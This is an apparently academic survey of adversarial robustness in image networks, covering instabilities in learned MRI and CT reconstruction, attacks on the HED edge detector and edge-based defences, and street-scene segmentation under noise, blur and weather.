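The first broad warning came from Antun, Renna and colleagues (2019), in *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction*. They tested six networks, four for MRI and two for computed tomography (CT), which reconstructs an image from X-ray projections. There were three tests:

- For tiny perturbations, an algorithm searched for a barely visible change $r$ to the image that would alter the network's output as much as possible.
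- For small structural changes, they added playing-card symbols or letters to the image, as stand-ins for a detail such as a small tumour, and checked whether the reconstruction still showed them.
- For changes in sampling, they gave the network more measurements than it had in training. A classical method improves when it gets more data.

| Network | Data used | Tiny perturbation | Small added detail | More samples |
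|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUTOMAP | MRI, 60% | severe distortion | kept | cannot vary |
| Deep MRI | MRI, 33% | severe distortion | kept | improves |
| MRI-VN | MRI, 15% | misleading artefacts | partly lost | no gain |
| DAGAN | MRI, 20% | – | blurred | gets worse |
| Med 50 | CT, 50 lines | moderately unstable | – | gets worse |
| Ell 50 | CT, 50 lines | – | lost entirely | gets worse |

A dash marks a combination for which the article describes no result. MRI-VN is a forerunner of the end-to-end VarNet.

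The most worrying failures were moderate ones, because they were harder to notice. The largest perturbation of Deep MRI produced an image that any doctor would reject. The smallest was invisible in the input but produced artefacts that Antun and colleagues considered hard to dismiss as non-physical. As the perturbation of AUTOMAP grew, a heart symbol in a brain image faded and then vanished. The rest of the image looked noisy, which would not arouse suspicion because noise is common in MRI.

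The structural tests are harder to interpret. Ell 50 was trained only on ellipses, so its failure with letters mainly shows the effect of an image unlike the training data. Antun and colleagues also noticed that networks highly stable in one of the first two tests tended to be highly unstable in the other. For example, Deep MRI preserved every symbol but was among the networks most easily disrupted by a tiny perturbation. There is a mathematical reason to expect this trade-off.

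### Why barely measured detail is fragile

Suppose two images differ by 1 in the $\ell_2$ norm, but their measurements differ by only 0.01. A reconstruction method recovers each image to within 0.1. Its two outputs must then differ by at least $1-0.1-0.1=0.8$. A change of 0.01 in the input has produced a change of 0.8 in the output, so the method amplifies this change at least 80 times. In general, if $\Psi$ is the method and it recovers both $x$ and $x'$ to within $\eta$,

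$$\frac{\|\Psi(Ax)-\Psi(Ax')\|}{\|Ax-Ax'\|}\;\ge\;\frac{\|x-x'\|-2\eta}{\|Ax-Ax'\|}.$$

This follows from the triangle inequality and holds for any reconstruction method, learned or not. It also limits how accurate a stable method can be. If a method never amplifies differences in its input more than 10 times, its outputs for these two images differ by at most 0.1. Its two errors must then add up to at least 0.9, so at least one of them is 0.45 or more.

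In *The troublesome kernel*, Gottschling, Antun and colleagues (2020) proved that a network becomes unstable when it accurately reconstructs two images whose difference lies in or near the kernel of the measurement, the set of image changes that do not affect the data. One small change to the data then makes a false detail appear, and another makes a real detail vanish. If a single MRI coil records a quarter of the frequencies of a 256 by 256 image, the kernel has 49,152 dimensions out of 65,536. With many coils there may be more measurements than pixels, but the theorem still applies if the difference between the two images barely affects the data. A low training error is enough to cause the instability if the training set contains such a pair.

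Gottschling and colleagues trained a network to recover a brain image with and without a tumour they had constructed for the purpose. The tumour has an $\ell_2$ norm of 0.4 in the image but only about 0.0056 in the measurements, because the scan samples mostly low frequencies and the tumour contains almost none. Recovering both images perfectly would therefore require amplifying the difference between their measurements by a factor of about 72. The researchers found small perturbations that made the network's reconstructions show a tumour in the healthy brain and omit it from the diseased one. They ran a classical sparse method only on the clean data, and it missed the tumour because the tumour lies close to the kernel of the measurement operator.

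Compressed sensing avoids the dilemma only when its assumptions hold. The restricted isometry property prevents two clearly different sparse signals from producing nearly identical measurements, which is why Gottschling and colleagues describe it as a form of "kernel awareness". Checking an image against the data, as VarNet does, does not guarantee stability, because a method that recovered both brains perfectly would match both sets of measurements and still be unstable.

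The theorem also covers random noise to some extent. Damaging perturbations fill a small ball, so noise with a continuous distribution has a nonzero, though possibly tiny, probability of landing in it. In one test of Deep MRI, Gottschling and colleagues added a single random noise pattern, not the worst of many, and the reconstruction contained a false dark area. One network and a few images are too little evidence to estimate how often this happens.

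### Stable networks that training may not find

A neural network can still be stable. One that ignores its input and returns the same grey image is perfectly stable, and some problems allow both accuracy and stability. Matthew Colbrook, Vegard Antun and Anders Hansen showed in 2022 that in some cases a stable and accurate network exists but no algorithm can compute it. They also described cases where an algorithm can. *Stabilizing Deep Tomographic Reconstruction* (2020) gives sparsity in levels as an example of a sufficient condition for this. Roughly, the image must have few large wavelet coefficients at each scale, with a separate limit for each scale. For such images, Colbrook and colleagues constructed networks called FIRENETs, whose design takes the kernel into account. *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations* (Buğday, Saeys and Peck,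 2026) describes FIRENETs as efficient to train and provably stable.

For classification, *The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI* (2021) similarly reports that training a network of fixed architecture on many simple problems yields a network that is either inaccurate or unstable, even though accurate and stable networks exist. Stability is easier to achieve when high accuracy is not required. *Deep neural networks can stably solve high-dimensional, noisy, non-linear inverse problems* (2022) argues that in heavy noise, networks can give solutions that are very robust relative to the noise level. These results are compatible because heavy noise already hides the faint details that would need large amplification to recover.

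### Attacking the classical methods too

Antun and colleagues had computed perturbations only against the networks, then tested sparse methods on the same perturbations. Genzel, Macdonald and März (2020), in *Solving Inverse Problems With Deep Neural Networks*, computed perturbations specifically against TV minimisation. Projected gradient descent needs the gradient of the reconstruction, but TV minimisation produces its reconstruction by solving an optimisation problem, so there is no explicit formula to differentiate. Genzel and colleagues therefore wrote out the solver's steps as a sequence, like the layers of a network, and computed the gradient through them.

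The researchers trained more than 25 networks on problems ranging from one-dimensional signals and handwritten digits to simulated scans of ellipses and real fastMRI knee scans. For each network and for total variation (TV) minimization, they searched for the measurement error of a given $\ell_2$ size that caused the greatest reconstruction error. In every setting, they found networks at least as robust as TV, even for piecewise constant signals, which suit TV perfectly. TV was more accurate on those signals when the data had no noise. With medium and high levels of random noise, the networks were clearly better. Deliberate perturbations did more harm than random noise of the same size for every method, and the gap was similar for TV and the networks.

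Under attack, TV blurred fine details of the knee, making the image look something like an oil painting. On the ellipses it showed staircasing and lost resolution. The networks' images stayed sharp, but at high noise levels they contained false ellipses in the simulated scans and false tiny vessels in the fat around the knee. The central part of the knee, which matters most to a doctor, remained largely intact. For someone tracing outlines, a false but sharp vessel may be more dangerous than an obvious blur, even if its $\ell_2$ error is smaller.

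Genzel and colleagues argue that the network did not create the false ellipses. When they applied TV to the network's perturbed measurements, the same ellipses appeared. The attack had apparently added the pattern of an ellipse to the data, and both methods reproduced it faithfully.

Darestani and colleagues used a similar design but reached a less reassuring conclusion, that each of the four methods they tested was vulnerable to perturbations computed against it. Using 10 knee images and perturbations at most 8% of the size of the measurements, they attacked a U-Net, VarNet, a classical method that assumes sparse wavelet coefficients, and ConvDecoder, a network fitted to each scan without training data. Perturbations computed for the U-Net had only a mild effect on the classical method, and vice versa.

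In plots by Darestani and colleagues, ConvDecoder looked slightly more robust than the U-Net and the classical method, and VarNet looked slightly less robust. They warn against ranking the methods on this evidence, because the search for a perturbation may get close to the worst case for one method but not for another.

### What explains the disagreement

Most of the conflict comes from which method each study attacked. Antun and colleagues showed that certain networks fail under perturbations that leave sparse methods unharmed. Darestani and colleagues reproduced that result and also found perturbations that harm sparse methods but not networks. The original experiment therefore supports the claim that networks can be unstable, but it did not measure how sparse methods perform in their own worst case. The two later studies agree more than their summaries suggest. Both found classical methods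 and networks comparably vulnerable, though one treats this as good news about networks and the other as a warning about all the methods. TV is not immune either, despite its proof of robustness, because real knee scans may not meet the proof's conditions and the constant in its bound can be large.

Noise in training is another difference. The images in fastMRI come from the same measurements that researchers later thin out, so the training data fit the model $y=Ax$ exactly, with no noise. Genzel and colleagues call this an "inverse crime", a term for testing a method on data that fit its model unrealistically well. During training, they added new random noise to the measurements on every pass through the data, a technique called jittering. In their test on handwritten digits, an iterative network trained without jittering broke down at about 15% adversarial noise, while the same network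 trained with it did not. They suspect that the networks in the 2019 tests were trained without noise. A lack of noise cannot be the whole explanation, because Antun and colleagues report that AUTOMAP, one of the worst-affected networks, was trained on data with added noise.

The choice of frequencies also matters. Genzel and colleagues got their good results on knees with a radial mask, which records lines through the centre of k-space in many directions. When they switched to the standard fastMRI mask, which keeps only some of the vertical lines, both TV and the network produced line-shaped artefacts under attack, even though the standard mask records more data (23% against 17%).

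Such a mask endangers the sharpness of a strong vertical boundary much more than its position. Moving the boundary by one pixel changes a single column of the image. The energy of that column is spread evenly over the horizontal frequencies, so a scan that keeps a quarter of them records a quarter of the energy, which is half the $\ell_2$ norm. Placing the boundary correctly to the pixel therefore requires an amplification of only about 2. If a vertical step from 0 to 1 is instead slightly blurred, so that the pixels on either side of it are 0.25 and 0.75, and the scan keeps only the lowest quarter of the horizontal frequencies, the change in the data is 16% of the change in the image. Telling the blurred edge from the sharp one then requires an amplification of about 6. Both factors are well below the 72 required for the faint tumour. A horizontal boundary across the whole picture loses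 nothing, because the scan records all of its frequencies.

Neither comparison included reconstruction methods that use a generative model, such as a diffusion model, as a prior. The triangle inequality also applies to these methods if they return one fixed image for each set of measurements. How they compare with a U-Net under attack has to be tested separately.

### Failures without an attacker

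Although nobody normally tampers with MRI scans, Darestani and colleagues justify studying worst cases by pointing to coil failures, magnet drift and patient movement, which disturb the measurements in ways that simple random noise does not describe. They also tested how well reconstruction methods handle two more ordinary problems, unfamiliar scans and small details.

All four methods lost a similar amount of quality when they were tested on knees scanned at Stanford with a different technique instead of fastMRI knees. The same happened when they were tuned on knees and tested on brains, or the other way round. The classical method also lost quality, although only a few of its settings had been tuned on the training data. Some images from the two trained networks also contained aliasing that the networks would normally have removed. The Stanford comparison makes VarNet look slightly better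 than it should, because the researchers first had to adjust the resolution of the new scans for it.

The hardest images in fastMRI were hard for every method. They contained more energy at high frequencies, which the scan samples only partly. Images with many fine outlines are therefore inherently harder to reconstruct.

To assess small details, Darestani and colleagues measured the squared error within regions that annotators had marked as real pathologies in 22 knee images. VarNet had the smallest error, followed by the U-Net, ConvDecoder and the classical method, the same order as for overall image quality. This is the best evidence here that networks preserve what doctors look for, but the test measured brightness inside a region, not the position of its outline. It also does not rule out complete misses. In the 2019 fastMRI competition, all the networks failed to show a tear in one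 patient's meniscus, a piece of cartilage in the knee.

Software that analyses a reconstructed image may still make errors even when the reconstruction is stable. Genzel and colleagues passed reconstructed digits to a network that classified them. Small perturbations of the measurements caused it to misclassify digits that a person could still easily recognise. This happened with both total variation (TV) and learned reconstruction. A network that outlines tumours on a reconstructed scan is presumably vulnerable to the same attack.

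### Adversarial training for reconstruction

Raj, Bresler and Li (2020), in *Improving Robustness of Deep-Learning-Based Image Reconstruction*, tried to make reconstruction networks robust by training them on perturbed measurements. Computing a new worst-case perturbation for every training image is slow, so they trained a second network to generate the perturbations. They trained the two networks alternately, one to cause large errors and the other to reconstruct the image despite the perturbations.

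They also criticised the way earlier attacks altered the image. An attack that adds $r$ to the image can change the data only by $Ar$, which excludes measurement errors that no image could produce. It also misses errors that become large when a method divides by a very small number. This objection matters little for single-coil MRI, because every measurement error corresponds to an image change of the same size. It matters more for CT and multi-coil scanners.

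For a purely linear method, Raj and colleagues worked out what adversarial training does. Take a scanner that measures one component of the image at full strength and another at strength $r$. The exact inverse divides the second measurement by $r$. Training against perturbations of size $\epsilon$, with equal weight on clean and perturbed data, replaces the factor $1/r$ by

$$\frac{r}{r^2+\epsilon^2/2}.$$

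With $r=0.01$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, the amplification falls from 100 to about 2, but the weak component is then reconstructed at about 2% of its true strength, even from perfect data. If that component were a faint lesion, it would practically disappear. Adversarial training makes the reconstruction more stable at the expense of detail, as the triangle inequality requires.

No such formula exists for nonlinear networks. Raj and colleagues report clear gains in robustness on handwritten digits and photographs of faces, but these experiments did not include medical scans.

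### A false line in the scan

Buğday and colleagues used an attack with a specific goal. They took a clean reconstruction, drew a short white line in its centre, and searched for a perturbation of the measurements that would make the network draw the line itself. If $z$ is the data, $F$ the reconstruction method, $y_t$ the image with the line and $m$ a mask that is 1 around the line and 0 elsewhere, the attack minimises

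$$\frac{\|m\odot(F(z+\delta)-y_t)\|_2^2}{\|m\|_1}+\frac{\|(1-m)\odot(F(z+\delta)-F(z))\|_2^2}{\|1-m\|_1}.$$

The first term is small when the line appears, and the second is small when the rest of the image stays the same. No entry of $\delta$ may exceed $10^{-6}$. The search took 150 small steps, each using the sign of the gradient, as in projected gradient descent.

The attacks targeted pretrained U-Nets and VarNets for fastMRI. The table compares clean and attacked versions, first of the simple zero-filled images and then of the reconstructions. PSNR measures the error relative to the brightest value, in decibels, so 50 dB is an error of about 0.3% of that value. SSIM compares local structure and is 1 for identical images. NRMSE is the error relative to the overall magnitude of the image's values.

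| Network, scans | PSNR, input | PSNR, output | SSIM, output | NRMSE, input | NRMSE, output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-Net, knee, one coil | 55.6 | 34.2 | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.17 |
| U-Net, knee, many coils | 50.4 | 28.5 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 0.23 |
| U-Net, brain, many coils | 61.7 | 26.0 | 0.68 | 0.01 | 0.76 |
| VarNet, knee, many coils | 50.7 | 31.7 | 0.93 | 0.02 | 0.42 |
| VarNet, brain, many coils | 60.1 | 41.7 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.10 |

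The inputs are practically indistinguishable, but the outputs differ far more. Results vary widely around the averages, especially for the U-Net on brains, where the standard deviation of SSIM is 0.34. In the published examples, the damage often extends well beyond the line. The shape of the knee joint changes, and brain images show folds that are absent from the clean reconstruction. These are plausible but false object boundaries, although Buğday and colleagues marked them by their own judgement.

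It is less certain how often the intended line appeared. Buğday and colleagues take the final value of the objective, almost always around $10^{-8}$ or less, as a sign of success, but this value depends on the scale of the data. In the single-coil case, a limit of $10^{-6}$ on the change to each frequency allows a typical change of at most $10^{-6}$ per pixel, assuming the usual normalisation of the Fourier transform. That change is about 1% of the image, so a typical pixel value is at most about $10^{-4}$. If the reconstruction has the same scale, a completely black output would give the second term a value of at most about $10^{-8}$. With typical pixels at $2\times10^{-5}$ and an intended line five times as bright, the first term would also be only $10^{-8}$ if the line were missing. The objective's final value would be informative only when compared with its value before the attack.

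The printed pseudocode raises another doubt because it clips the real part of the perturbed measurements to the range from 0 to 1. These values can be negative, and clipping would set every negative value to 0. If the experiments used the pseudocode as printed, the search ran on far more distorted data than the nearly identical inputs in the table. The similarity scores do not depend on the loss, and they remain the better evidence that the reconstructions changed.

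Buğday and colleagues also conclude that ordinary noise could easily cause such hallucinations in practice. Their experiments do not test this, since they do not compare adversarial noise with random noise of the same size. Genzel and colleagues found a large gap between the effects of random and adversarial noise, which makes the conclusion doubtful as a general claim.

Detecting an attack is a separate problem, because a hospital has no clean reconstruction for comparison. Buğday and colleagues compared each network's output with a TV reconstruction from the same data, on the assumption that TV would not show the false structure. The PSNR, NRMSE and SSIM scores for clean and attacked scans overlapped almost completely, so no threshold could separate them reliably. Part of the reason may be that TV and network reconstructions differ all over the image for harmless reasons, such as texture.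 A line of 30 by 2 pixels covers only 0.06% of a 320 by 320 image, so it barely changes an average over the whole image. Comparing region by region might work better, but it would still fail if the perturbation put the same structure into the TV image, as happened with Genzel and colleagues' false ellipses at higher noise levels. Buğday and colleagues decided against training a network as a detector because attackers have repeatedly adapted their perturbations to get past such detectors. They recommend looking for methods with proofs instead.

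## A learned edge detector under attack

Unlike an MRI reconstruction network, which has to get more than edges right, an edge detector only estimates the probability that an edge runs through each pixel. Cosgrove and Yuille (2019) attacked a well-known edge detection network in *Adversarial Examples for Edge Detection*, so their results measure damage to edges directly.

### How HED finds edges

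In *Holistically-Nested Edge Detection*, Xie and Tu (2015) built the detector HED from VGG16, a network that classifies photographs. HED processes the image in five stages, each on a coarser grid than the one before. A value in the first stage depends on a patch of 5 by 5 pixels, and a value in the fifth on a patch of 196 by 196. A small patch can show a jump in brightness, but telling an animal's outline from a stripe in its coat requires a larger one.

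Each stage has its own side output, which Xie and Tu trained to match boundaries drawn by people. If $a^{(m)}$ is the score that side output $m$ gives a pixel, the fused estimate is

$$\hat y_{\text{fuse}}=\sigma\Big(\sum_{m=1}^{5}h_m\,a^{(m)}\Big),$$

where the weights $h_m$ are learned and $\sigma$ converts the total into a probability. The final edge map is the average of the fused map and the five side maps.

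Evaluators score such a map by thinning it to narrow lines, keeping the pixels above a threshold and comparing them with the human drawings. The ODS F-score is the F-measure, $2PR/(P+R)$ for precision $P$ and recall $R$, at the single threshold that works best for the whole set of images. On BSDS500, a collection of photographs with hand-drawn boundaries, HED scored 0.782, close to the human score of 0.80.

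### Four attacks on the edge map

Cosgrove and Yuille attacked HED on the 200 test images of BSDS500. Their method resembles projected gradient descent but adds momentum, so each step also depends on earlier gradients:

$$g_{n+1}=\mu\,g_n+\frac{\nabla_X L}{\|\nabla_X L\|_1},\qquad X_{n+1}=\mathrm{Clip}\big[X_n+\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(g_{n+1})\big].$$

They took 10 steps of $\alpha=2$ grey levels with $\mu=0.5$, and clipping kept every pixel within the budget. There were four goals:

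- The untargeted attack increases the error relative to the human-drawn boundaries.
- Suppression pushes the output towards a map with no edges.
- Activation pushes it towards an edge at every pixel.
- Inversion pushes it towards a map with edges and non-edges swapped.

The last three minimise the distance to a chosen target, so their steps have a minus sign in place of the plus.

Activation required a change to the loss. About 90% of pixels in a typical photograph are not edges, so Xie and Tu had multiplied the edge term by the share of non-edge pixels to stop the network from ignoring edges. When the target has an edge everywhere, that share is zero, so the loss and its gradient are zero too. Cosgrove and Yuille instead weighted the edge and non-edge terms equally.

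The table gives the ODS F-score as the budget grows, in grey levels out of 255.

| Goal | Budget 0 | Budget 1 | Budget 2 | Budget 4 | Budget 8 | Budget 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | 0.775 | 0.720 | 0.680 | 0.636 | 0.588 | 0.545 |
| Inversion | 0.775 | 0.728 | 0.637 | 0.445 | 0.332 | 0.312 |
| Suppression | 0.775 | 0.752 | 0.731 | 0.702 | 0.645 | 0.573 |
| Activation | 0.775 | 0.756 | 0.726 | 0.684 | 0.642 | 0.580 |

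If precision and recall are equal, a score of 0.312 means fewer than a third of the marked pixels are right and the detector finds fewer than a third of the true boundary pixels. Some perturbations are large enough to see at a budget of 16, but inversion does most of its damage by a budget of 4. All of these scores are upper bounds on robustness, and ten steps is a short search. If the step size stayed at 2 for the smallest budgets, the search there was also crude, because a single step can move a pixel from one limit to the other when the budget is 1.

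Suppression and activation lowered the score less than inversion did. Cosgrove and Yuille attribute this to averaging the side outputs and thinning the lines, which protected the final map even though the raw output changed. The scoring threshold probably helped too. An attack that halved every probability would leave the F-score unchanged, because the best threshold would also halve. A system with a fixed threshold could lose those edges. In one example, suppression left the outline of a buffalo detectable, but with a much lower probability.

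### Which edges survived

The attacks usually failed to remove clear, high-contrast edges, such as the outline of a leg. They succeeded more often where the detector depended on wider context, such as at the boundary between a mountain and the sky. Cosgrove and Yuille base this on example images and do not score the two kinds of edge separately. The pattern is consistent with the rule that an attack can shrink a brightness step by at most twice the budget. At a budget of 16, a step of 100 grey levels remains at least 68.

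They also attacked each side output alone. Side outputs 2 to 5 were easier to disrupt than the first, which they say may be because deeper outputs depend on more of the network's weights or on more pixels. Each estimate uses 25 pixels in the first side output and up to 38,416 in the fifth, where an attacker can therefore combine many more small changes. The experiment cannot separate the two explanations, because the numbers of weights and pixels both increase with depth in HED. The outputs that are easier to disrupt are also the ones that distinguish object boundaries from other edges.

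### Transfer to classifiers and segmentation

Perturbations computed against HED also damaged networks trained for other tasks. Cosgrove and Yuille perturbed ImageNet photographs with a budget of 16, using HED's output where they had no human-drawn boundaries. The version that most harmed VGG16, an activation attack that randomly resized the image during the search, cut the network's accuracy from 71.3% to 14.3%. Some transfer was to be expected because HED is derived from VGG16, but the accuracy of ResNet152, which has a different design, also fell from 78.0% to 43.7%.

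The control for the activation attack without resizing was to shuffle the perturbation's pixels, which keeps the size of the changes but destroys their pattern. DeepLabv3+ is a semantic segmentation network, tested here on the PASCAL VOC 2012 images.

| Network and score | Clean | Edge attack | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, accuracy | 71.3% | 15.9% | 65.1% |
| ResNet152, accuracy | 78.0% | 45.9% | 74.9% |
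| DeepLabv3+, mIoU | 0.822 | 0.553 | 0.775 |

Most of the damage therefore comes from the pattern. The mIoU figures do not measure how far outlines moved. In the published example, the network misses a sofa altogether.

Attacks on the classifiers transferred much less well. An attack on VGG16 reduced its accuracy to 2.3% but left ResNet152 at 74.9%, and perturbations computed against ResNet18 did not change HED's F-score. Cosgrove and Yuille suggest that all these networks may rely on low-level cues that HED also uses, but they do not establish the cause.

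Simply weakening the edges in an image does not have the same effect. *Almost for Free* (2026) tests an attack that subtracts the output of an edge filter from the image in a single step. The attack fooled some classifiers, but high success rates were hard to reach. Compared with random noise that distorted the image equally, it did worse against a VGG network, equally well against a ResNet and only slightly better against an Inception network.

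### Edge maps as a defence

Since a small perturbation cannot erase a strong edge from an image, several researchers have tried to protect classifiers by giving them edge maps. The classifier then has less access to the colours and textures that attacks exploit. But the system now includes an edge extractor, which an attacker can also target.

Borji (2020), in *Shape Defense Against Adversarial Attacks*, added a Canny edge map as an extra input channel and trained the network adversarially. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the network kept 66.1% accuracy under 40-step PGD with a budget of 8, compared with 45.0% for the same training on images alone. However, the attack treated the edge map as a separate input that it could alter freely, and the defence then replaced the altered map with one computed from the perturbed image. Without that replacement, the edge-trained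 network scored only 15.5%. The 66.1% therefore doesn't measure how well the network would do against an attack through the Canny step.

Borji attacked a classifier through HED, the learned edge extractor that supplied its edge maps. Five-step PGD with a budget of 8 cut the classifier's accuracy from 79.3% to 0.3% on 500 images from ten ImageNet classes. A classifier that used Canny edges scored 54.8% on the same perturbed images, compared with 76.7% on clean ones. Borji takes this as support for Canny, whose output is strictly edge or no edge. But the perturbed images were optimised against HED, so this test does not measure Canny's worst case.

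Sun, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Can Shape Structure Features Improve Model Robustness under Diverse Adversarial Settings?*, attacked Canny itself. Ordinary PGD stalls there, because a tiny change to the image usually leaves a yes-or-no edge map exactly as it was and the gradient is zero. Sun and colleagues got round this with a differentiable approximation of Canny, which supplies a usable gradient. They tested three extractors on Fashion MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothing, with 40 steps and a budget of 25:

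- With RCF, accuracy fell from 90.2% to 0.2%. RCF is a learned detector that generalises HED by using features from all convolutional layers, as *Recent Advances in the Applications of Convolutional Neural Networks to Medical Image Contour Detection* (2017) explains.
- With ordinary Canny, it fell from 88.3% to 40.0%.
- With their own variant, Robust Canny, it fell from 87.0% to 76.8%.

Canny blurs the image, measures how steeply brightness changes at each pixel, thins the result to lines and keeps the strong ones. Before thinning, Robust Canny also sets every slope below a cut-off to zero, which removes many of the weak false edges that an attack creates.

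The cut-off also removes faint real edges. With a budget of 25 grey levels, an attacker can create a step of 50 in a flat area by brightening one side of a line by 25 and darkening the other by 25. A cut-off that blocks every such step also deletes real edges with a contrast below 50. A real edge would need a contrast of about 100 to be certain to survive, because the attack can reduce its contrast by 50. A pedestrian in a grey coat against a grey wall would have no outline in such a map, even without an attack. Sun and colleagues likewise report that stronger blurring and higher thresholds in Canny improve robustness but reduce accuracy on clean images.

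The method worked best on images with simple outlines. The next table shows its accuracy and that of adversarial training on ordinary images, in percent, after 10 and 40 steps of PGD. CelebA contains faces, and the last three datasets contain more cluttered photographs. For those three, Sun and colleagues combined Robust Canny edges with edges from a small neural network.

| Dataset | Adversarial training, 10 steps | 40 steps | Edge maps, 10 steps | 40 steps |
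|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion MNIST | 74.8 | 72.6 | 78.5 | 76.8 |
| CelebA | 82.6 | 81.3 | 84.4 | 82.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 45.8 | 44.2 | 45.3 | 33.1 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 23.7 | 22.3 | 24.5 | 19.5 |
| ImageNet | 30.5 | 30.2 | 31.2 | 22.7 |

On cluttered photographs, the two defences look equally accurate after 10 attack steps, but edge maps are clearly less accurate after 40. On CIFAR-10, accuracy drops by 12 points from 10 to 40 steps with edge maps, and by less than 2 with adversarial training. A longer attack might well reduce the accuracy of edge maps further. Sun and colleagues also tested the parts of the combined map separately on CIFAR-10. Learned edges alone gave 87.1% accuracy on clean images and 0.8% under attack, while Robust Canny edges alone gave 67.9% and 36.3%.

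Edge maps gave a small and inconsistent benefit against common corruptions such as noise, blur and fog. Compared with an undefended network, accuracy rose from 67.2% to 71.7% on CIFAR-10 but fell from 27.4% to 22.6% on Tiny ImageNet.

### Edge detection inside the classifier

Other researchers have built edge detection into the classifier. Le and Kayal (2020), in *Revisiting Edge Detection in Convolutional Neural Networks*, replaced the first layer with units that respond to

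$$\sum_c \alpha_c\,\big|\,w\cdot(p_c-\bar p_c)\,\big|+b .$$

Here $p_c$ is a small patch in colour channel $c$, $\bar p_c$ is its average brightness, and $w$ is a pattern of weights shared by all the channels. The weights $\alpha_c$ and the constant $b$ are learned. In a photographic negative, every difference from the average changes sign but keeps its absolute value. On CIFAR-10, a standard network's accuracy fell from 82.8% on normal images to 32.7% on negatives, while the version with edge units fell only from 77.5% to 76.3%. Le and Kayal did not test adversarial perturbations. The units add up many weighted pixel values, so an attacker could presumably align small changes with the weights.

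*Edge Detectors Can Make Deep Convolutional Neural Networks More Robust* (2024) reports that networks with four types of learnable edge detector were more accurate than the original networks under FGSM, PGD and a third standard attack. This is a weak comparison, because PGD reduced the accuracy of the undefended networks in Sun and colleagues' tests to almost zero. *Edge-Based Learning for Improved Classification Under Adversarial Noise* (2025) also reports that edge features withstand adversarial noise much better than raw images in classifying brain tumour and COVID scans. Such a comparison shows worst-case robustness only if the attack is computed through the edge extractor.

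Training a network to rely more on shape has also had mixed results. Cosgrove and Yuille tested a ResNet50 trained partly on images with altered textures. It was more accurate than the standard version under an activation attack (48.8% compared with 35.0%) but less accurate under the untargeted attack (41.0% compared with 46.2%). *Universal Adversarial Robustness of Texture and Shape-Biased Models* (2019) reports a similar pattern for universal perturbations, each of which works on many images. A preference for shape changed which features were vulnerable but did not stop the attacks.

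Newer edge detectors use transformers, which directly relate distant parts of an image, or diffusion models, which form an edge map by gradually removing noise. A search of preprints from June 2024 onwards found no adversarial tests of either type of detector, so their robustness is unknown. If HED's deeper outputs were vulnerable because of their wide field of view, transformers may well have the same weakness.

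## Street-scene segmentation under noise, blur and bad weather

Darkness, fog, a dirty lens and image compression can degrade a car's camera images without any attacker. Researchers often measure the effect on Cityscapes, for which annotators labelled every pixel of 5,000 street photographs from 50 cities. Most work uses 19 of its classes, including road, sidewalk, pole, person and rider, with 2,975 images for training and 500 for testing. The studies discussed here report mIoU, so they give only indirect evidence about object boundaries.

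### Corrupted copies of clean photographs

Kamann and Rother trained networks on clean images only and tested them on altered copies of the 500 test images. They added the noise or fog with software, so the original labels still fit. Only the lens distortions move objects, so they distorted the labels for those images in the same way.

To compare a model with a reference model under corruption $c$, they add up what each lacks of a perfect score over the severity levels $s$:

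$$\mathrm{CD}_c=\frac{\sum_s\,(1-\mathrm{mIoU}_{s,c})}{\sum_s\,(1-\mathrm{mIoU}^{\,\text{ref}}_{s,c})}.$$

A value below 100% means the model does better than the reference. A second measure, the relative corruption degradation, first subtracts each model's shortfall on clean images, so it compares how much the two models' scores fell. The two measures can rank models differently. Under defocus blur, the PSPNet network drops from 78.8 to 53.2 and the smaller ICNet from 65.9 to 44.6. With ICNet as the reference, PSPNet's corruption degradation is 85%, because it still scores higher under blur. Its relative degradation is 120%, because it lost 25.6 points and ICNet lost 21.3.

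### Which corruptions do the most damage

The table gives mIoU in percent for four of the networks, all designed before 2020. ResNet-101 and Xception-71 are two backbones, or feature extractors, for the segmentation network DeepLabv3+. GSCNN has a separate branch for object outlines. Each figure is an average over the available severity levels, but the noise figures cover only the three mildest of five.

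| Corruption | ResNet-101 | Xception-71 | PSPNet | GSCNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.1 | 78.6 | 78.8 | 80.9 |
| Realistic lens blur | 75.2 | 76.4 | 76.9 | 80.3 |
| Motion blur | 59.1 | 64.1 | 59.8 | 58.9 |
| Defocus blur | 56.3 | 60.9 | 53.2 | 58.4 |
| Gaussian noise | 13.2 | 14.9 | 11.0 | 5.5 |
| Camera-like noise | 39.9 | 50.2 | 32.4 | 29.7 |
| JPEG compression | 37.4 | 40.2 | 21.4 | 12.0 |
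| Fog | 55.1 | 64.1 | 34.4 | 67.9 |
| Snow | 11.9 | 18.8 | 8.4 | 12.4 |
| Frost | 22.7 | 20.2 | 16.2 | 32.6 |

Noise, snow, frost and strong compression harm segmentation the most. Kamann and Rother point out that these disturb the texture of surfaces, whereas blur, brightness changes and lens distortion leave it more or less recognisable. Realistic lens blur, which they simulated with optical design software, lowers most networks' scores by only about 2 points.

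The ranking depends partly on how the test defines its severity levels. Camera-like noise looks much less harmful than Gaussian noise, but it was also weaker. Even at level 3, its average signal-to-noise ratio on Cityscapes is 14.4, higher than the 13.2 for Gaussian noise at level 1. The results therefore don't show that networks cope better with camera-like noise than with Gaussian noise of the same strength.

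GSCNN has the highest score of the four on clean images and in fog, but the lowest under both kinds of noise and under JPEG compression. Its outline branch evidently did not make it robust to noise. The comparison does not show that the branch caused the weakness, because GSCNN differs from the other networks in other ways too.

### Why boundaries are exposed

Blur mixes the brightness on the two sides of a boundary. An even blur leaves the midpoint of a long, straight edge in place but flattens the slope, which makes the position easier to mistake. If the edge has contrast $h$ and the blur is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$, the steepest slope is

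$$\frac{h}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}} .$$

For $h=0.3$, the brightness slope at the edge's midpoint is 0.04 per pixel at $\sigma=3$ and 0.017 at $\sigma=7$. A brightness error of 0.05 therefore moves the apparent midpoint by about 1 pixel at $\sigma=3$ and 3 pixels at $\sigma=7$.

Narrow objects also fade, because blur spreads their brightness over the background. At $\sigma=7$, the contrast at the object's centre falls from 0.3 to 0.07 for a pole 4 pixels wide, and to 0.18 for a distant pedestrian measuring 30 by 12 pixels. The middle of a nearby truck keeps its full contrast.

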